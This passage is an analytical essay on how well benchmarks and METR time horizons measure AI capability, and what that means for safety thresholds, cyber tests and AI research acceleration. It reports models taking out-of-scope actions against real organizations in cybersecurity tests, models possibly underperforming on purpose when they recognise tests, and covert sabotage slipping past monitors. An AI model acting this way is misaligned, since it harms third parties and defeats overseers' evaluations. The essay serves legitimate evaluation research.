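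The same summary says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two verdicts are compatible if METR's bar is lower than its staff's standard for work they would use. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a change from one verbal grade to another doesn't give a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

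METR had seen similar weaknesses in Mythos 5, which sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focused on poorly chosen measures of success. Software maintenance calls for this kind of judgement. For instance, a developer may have to choose between patching an old module and replacing it, and the consequences may not be clear for a year.

### Doubts about the level

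Each agent's time horizon is uncertain even for the tasks that METR tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the uncertainty partly to the small number of very long tasks, whose human completion times are also more often guesses. The estimate is even less certain when an agent seldom fails, because METR can't locate the task length at which it fails half the time.

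These intervals leave out errors in the human task times. A November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction.

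Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR counts only successes, so if one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up, METR records three hours. Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, and that often fewer than half of the people attempting the longer tasks succeeded. But some gave up because METR's payment scheme rewarded moving on quickly, so their quitting is weak evidence that the tasks were hard. Using a maintainer's times would lower the horizons.

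Equal ratios between time horizons also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

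Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used. It mostly changes the estimates for older models, those with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For current models, the concern is that difficulty may also rise unevenly with length among tasks longer than those in the 228-task set. If 20-hour tasks were barely harder than 10-hour ones, a doubling of the horizon in that range would reflect little improvement.

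The sharpest dispute is about realism. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* responds to the many people who share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference too. It says on its website that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and come from a few fields, and because its human times are for people new to the work. It adds that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, as happened in its reviews of patches. The dispute is therefore less about what METR measured than about how much can be concluded from the graph.

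The figures that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's work suggest much shorter time horizons than METR-style estimates do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two by model and finds that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models of September 2026, Naam puts the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

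Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and not from a direct METR measurement, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Another part could come from whose working time sets the length of a task. If OpenAI timed its tasks by employees who know the code, the ratios of 5 to 18 from METR's repository would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Some of the staff's tasks may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of even the shortest tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Naam's exact multiples therefore deserve little trust. But they are consistent with METR's evidence that horizons are shorter on messy work, and a team that needs 80% reliability on its own code shouldn't plan around a 50% horizon measured on METR's tasks.

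### Doubts about the trend

An error in the estimate of current time horizons affects forecasts much less than an error in their growth rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if each doubling took twice as long.

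The measured trend has held up well under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth either. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's original horizons. METR's graph may track ability on these tasks reliably even where its units are wrong. In the discussion of *how to game the metr plot*, a critique from December 2025, one reader argued that there was too little data for reliable conclusions, citing Claude Opus 4.5's interval of under 2 hours to over 20. Another replied that the exponential trend also appears with many curves other than the logistic. They can both be right, since errors that move all the horizons up or down together don't change the doubling time.

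ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error that could change the growth estimate and can't be checked with the public data. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If they finished faster than the people who attempted the easy tasks would have, the long tasks would look too short. Recent models' time horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

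When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long the easiest fixes take, which shortens the measured horizons of weak models and makes later progress look faster. A doubling time from a coding benchmark depends on whose time estimates it uses as well as on the models.

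It is less certain whether the trend extends to other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though the horizons themselves differed widely. In a reply to readers, the Transformer essayist argues that this isn't independent support, because many of those benchmarks use guessed human times, they have similar problems with realism, and AI companies train their models aggressively for all of them. The training matters most for forecasts about maintenance. Developers can easily train a model on tasks that a program can score, so progress on those tasks may be faster than on tasks where a mistake is discovered months later. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which protects against leaked answers but not against training on similar tasks.

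Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. This is the most direct evidence that the two trends differ. However, it covers only four months at one company, and staff may have assigned harder tasks as the models improved.

The past trend in time horizons doesn't determine the future one. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable statistical models to the results for METR's 228 tasks. The models fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

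How long the owner of an old system must wait for agents to handle longer jobs depends on how fast their time horizon on that system grows, as well as on where it stands now. Suppose an agent's horizon there is 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's highest figure. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, it will reach 27 hours in a year. If it doubles half as fast, it will take two years, and by then METR's figure will be a hundred times as high as it is now. Measuring the growth rate would require running successive models on the same set of maintenance jobs from that system, and timing people who are new to the system on those jobs.

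## Consequences for autonomy and dangerous-capability evaluations

AI developers also use test scores to judge how dangerous their models are. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack. An autonomy evaluation tests how much a model can do without human help. Many tasks in both kinds of evaluation resemble those in coding benchmarks, with a clear goal, an isolated environment and an automatic score, so their scores may differ from real performance for similar reasons. When a company overestimates a coding agent, it gets bad patches. The risk in these evaluations is that a developer underestimates a model and releases it without adequate safeguards.

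### Thresholds in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model abilities warrant stronger safeguards. The developer sets thresholds for those abilities, tests new models for signs that they are close to one, and decides whether it can rule out a model having crossed it. If it can't, the framework calls for measures such as tighter security or limits on who may use the model.

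*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which took effect in July 2026. The OpenAI thresholds below come from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google's come from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | AI research | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Not a separate threat model in its August 2026 risk report |
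| OpenAI, "High" level | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws |
| Google | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: AI can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

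Google explained in November 2025 that acceleration and automation would probably appear together, but that either could increase some risks by itself.

These thresholds describe effects on a company's research or on the world, not test scores. A developer must therefore argue from test results about whether a model has reached a threshold, and that argument depends on how well the tests predict those effects. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in its safety decisions, so the faults its auditors found in SWE-bench Pro affect those decisions as well as the leaderboard.

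### Two opposite errors

The argument that scores overstate autonomy runs as follows:

1. Autonomy tests mostly use self-contained tasks with clear goals and quick feedback.
2. Sustained work in a real organization involves vague goals, knowledge held by colleagues, and mistakes that affect later work.
3. Agents do much worse under those conditions.
4. A test score therefore exaggerates what an agent can sustain without people.

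METR's description of its own tasks largely matches the first step. The evidence that agents do worse on messier work is also strong. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, for instance, agents did far worse on long chains of requests than on single ones.

The argument is weaker for dangers that don't require an agent to sustain the work alone. AI can speed up research a great deal while people still set the goals and settle the unclear cases. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

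The opposite argument is that scores understate what a model can do:

1. A score records what a model achieved with particular prompts, tools and spending, and someone else may get more out of it.
2. Some tests reject correct work.
3. A test that models have nearly mastered can't show how much more they could do.
4. The model's real ability may therefore be well above its score.

The first step concerns elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's full ability. Its effect can be large. GLM-5, for example, scored very differently on SWE-EVO with two different harnesses. Saturation is also common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. The second step is less one-sided, because faulty tests pass wrong answers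 as well as failing correct ones.

A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Both arguments can be right about the same model, since the first concerns reliability over long periods and the second concerns the best the model can do. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the two errors cancel out. The costs of the errors also differ. If safeguards cost C and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost L, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance p that the model is dangerous satisfies

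p × L > C

If L is 200 times C, that means any chance above 0.5%. A developer in that position needs good evidence of how capable the model could be, not just a best estimate of its typical performance.

### Upkeep and attack

Software maintenance requires nearly every change to hold, because one bad change can stop a payroll run. An attacker who doesn't care which organization they break into may need only one success. If each target has an independent 5% chance of falling, the chance of at least one success among 60 targets is

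1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

For maintenance, where an agent needs an unbroken run of sound changes, the same calculation gives the opposite result:

| Success rate per attempt | All 60 changes hold | At least one of 60 targets falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | 45% |
| 5% | almost 0% | 95% |
| 95% | 5% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 55% | almost 100% |

An agent that is useless for maintenance could still be dangerous, so a developer can't take poor results on legacy systems as evidence that a model is safe from misuse.

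However, attempts on different targets aren't independent. They may all rely on the same ability, and if the model lacks it, every attempt fails. Suppose a model's approach has a 50% chance of working on 10% of targets and a 50% chance of working on none. The average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts falls to about 50%. If the approach works on either every target or none, trying 60 targets gives the attacker no better chance of success than trying one.

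If defenders notice the campaign after 20 attempts and block the rest, the chance of success in the original example falls from 95% to 64%. They may also share a warning or repair the flaw for everyone.

Attackers who want a particular target, such as one power company, gain nothing from weaker organizations elsewhere. A serious attack also usually takes several steps, so each attempt depends on reliability across all of them. With ten steps and an 80% chance of success at each, an attempt succeeds about 11% of the time. Retrying can make up for such low reliability if failed attempts use few resources and don't alert anyone.

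### Simulated networks and real intrusions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a test it reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

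Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. A score that counted only whether the model retrieved the data would have left out these actions.

Other models entered real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they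 had done.

One of the cases illustrates how attack differs from upkeep, since an attack can do harm even if it succeeds against only one of many targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and eventually broke into one company's application. The model stopped after it determined that the system had nothing to do with its test.

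These cases prove that the models could enter some real systems. They don't give a success rate, because nobody chose the targets systematically or counted comparable attempts. They also don't show that the models would have attacked organizations they knew to be real, although the recklessness Anthropic describes is a bad sign.

Anthropic disclosed three of the four cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

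The scan of 9,000 targets is consistent with both sides of the argument about repeated attempts. Cheap, persistent scanning lets an attacker find poorly defended organizations, even if the average success rate is low. But well-defended organizations may be almost as safe after a thousand attempts as after one. An average success rate hides this difference, so evaluators should report results separately for well-defended and poorly defended networks.

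### Acceleration at Anthropic

For AI research, the most detailed outside evidence on whether a developer has crossed a threshold is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures:

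| Measure of Anthropic's progress | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark results | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The earlier rate is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would still be about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

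These estimates put Anthropic very close to its threshold. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There, it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a factor above two plausible, although it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low.

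By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company already has. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

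The index is built from benchmark results, so all the doubts about benchmarks apply to it. It can show that scores are rising nearly twice as fast, but not that the models' judgement or reliability on messy work is improving at the same rate. One of METR's two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4 is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR had other evidence, but it says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Still, it would be hard to dismiss the finding because of the redactions, since METR saw that evidence before reaching it.

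Measuring the amount of code would give a much larger figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Demirer and colleagues found a similar difference on GitHub, where commits rose far more than releases.

### Google's findings

In October, by contrast, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research, and said that AI was automating parts of the work while people remained involved. AI already generates half of the new code at Google, according to a 2026 figure from its parent company, Alphabet, cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

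AI can write half of the code without speeding up the whole process by much. If AI makes a fraction a of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If writing code took 20% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.22. Even instant coding would raise that to only 1.25. Faster coding also lets researchers try ideas they would otherwise have skipped, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

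In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the help was recent or replaced other sources of progress. The report probably deserves more weight than an executive's interview remarks because it is a formal safety assessment. But in both cases the company was assessing itself, and only Anthropic has had an outside assessment as detailed as METR's.

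### A laboratory's own code

Much of an AI laboratory's code differs from a legacy system. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so many of the people who wrote its code are probably still there to explain it. Researchers can often measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher, and they can throw away an experiment that fails. In a study by He and colleagues, AI raised developers' output much more in a company's newer repositories than in its older ones. If the same is true at AI laboratories, results from old payroll systems would understate how much AI can help those laboratories.

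Research is more like attacking software than maintaining it, because a few successes can make up for many failures. If 5% of proposed improvements work, a laboratory can test 60 and keep the three that do, as long as it can tell which ones worked and has enough computing time to test them. When each test needs a lot of computing time, choosing which ideas to test takes judgement, which METR found to be a weakness of current models.

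Other parts of the code must be as reliable as a bank's software. The systems that run large training jobs and store the models must keep working while many teams change them. Google's code is much older than Anthropic's, which might explain some of the difference between their findings, although nobody has tested this.

If agents write most of a new codebase, it can quickly become as poorly understood as a legacy system. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. After a few years, a laboratory could have a large system that no employee ever understood.

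### Limited capability as a safety argument

A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its intentions. Anthropic's August risk report makes this argument, among others. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

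The results on long-lived software give this argument some support. Hidden sabotage, like maintenance, requires nearly every step to go right. A model with a 95% chance of keeping each step hidden would have only a 5% chance of hiding 60 steps in a row. Many copies of a model could each try, but most would fail where the same company's monitors could see them. Those failures protect the company only if the monitors work and people act on the first warnings. Examples withheld from the public version of the risk report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

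The argument also stops working as models improve. If a harmful plan requires eight times a model's current time horizon, models would reach that length in about 11 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizon is measured on cleaner tasks than sabotage would involve, so the date could be later. Better elicitation could bring the date forward without any new model.

METR had accepted a similar conclusion on similar grounds in its review of the February risk report, where it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence that the model could not do such research, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

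A lack of reports is reasonable evidence against large-scale automation, which would be hard to miss, but much weaker evidence against covert sabotage, which would succeed only if nobody reported it. Limited capability can therefore justify judging a particular model low-risk today, but each new model needs fresh evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

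### Evidence to add to a score

An evaluator can get more out of a test without writing new tasks:

- An audit of failed and passed tasks shows how many of the results are wrong.
- Runs with several harnesses and budgets show whether elicitation was adequate. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't found the model's limit.
- Repeated runs give both the chance of an unbroken series of successes, which matters for autonomy, and the chance of at least one success, which matters for misuse.
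- A review of transcripts reveals actions outside the task, like those in AISI's test.

To test autonomy, evaluators should have agents work for weeks on code they have already changed, with requirements they must get from other people, and have experts grade the result. To test cyberattack capability, they should simulate a network with defenders who can notice and respond. They should also include the strongest internal models where they can. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is much harder to see in data on its public models alone.

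For AI research, an evaluator also needs records of what happens inside the company. Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks may not reflect real automation, because they focus on software engineering and leave out the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. They propose a set of measures that companies could track:

| Question | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | Number of researchers, how they spend their time, use of computing power, share of spending on capital rather than staff |
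| Does AI make people faster? | Randomized comparisons of people with and without AI, staff surveys |
| Can people still oversee the work? | AI's role in high-stakes decisions, its access permissions, later checks for errors that reviewers missed |
| Is AI undermining the work? | Number and severity of subversion incidents |

According to the paper, none of these measures is sufficient alone. For example, rising use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in its work are rising too. Checking afterwards which errors escaped review takes the most effort of the oversight measures, but it comes closest to the outer-loop signals that matter for old software. The paper proposes that companies share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

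Staff surveys are the easiest of these measures to misread. METR's early-2025 trial found that developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In the February risk report, METR found that the survey sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Outside evaluators should therefore see the individual responses as well as the company's summary.
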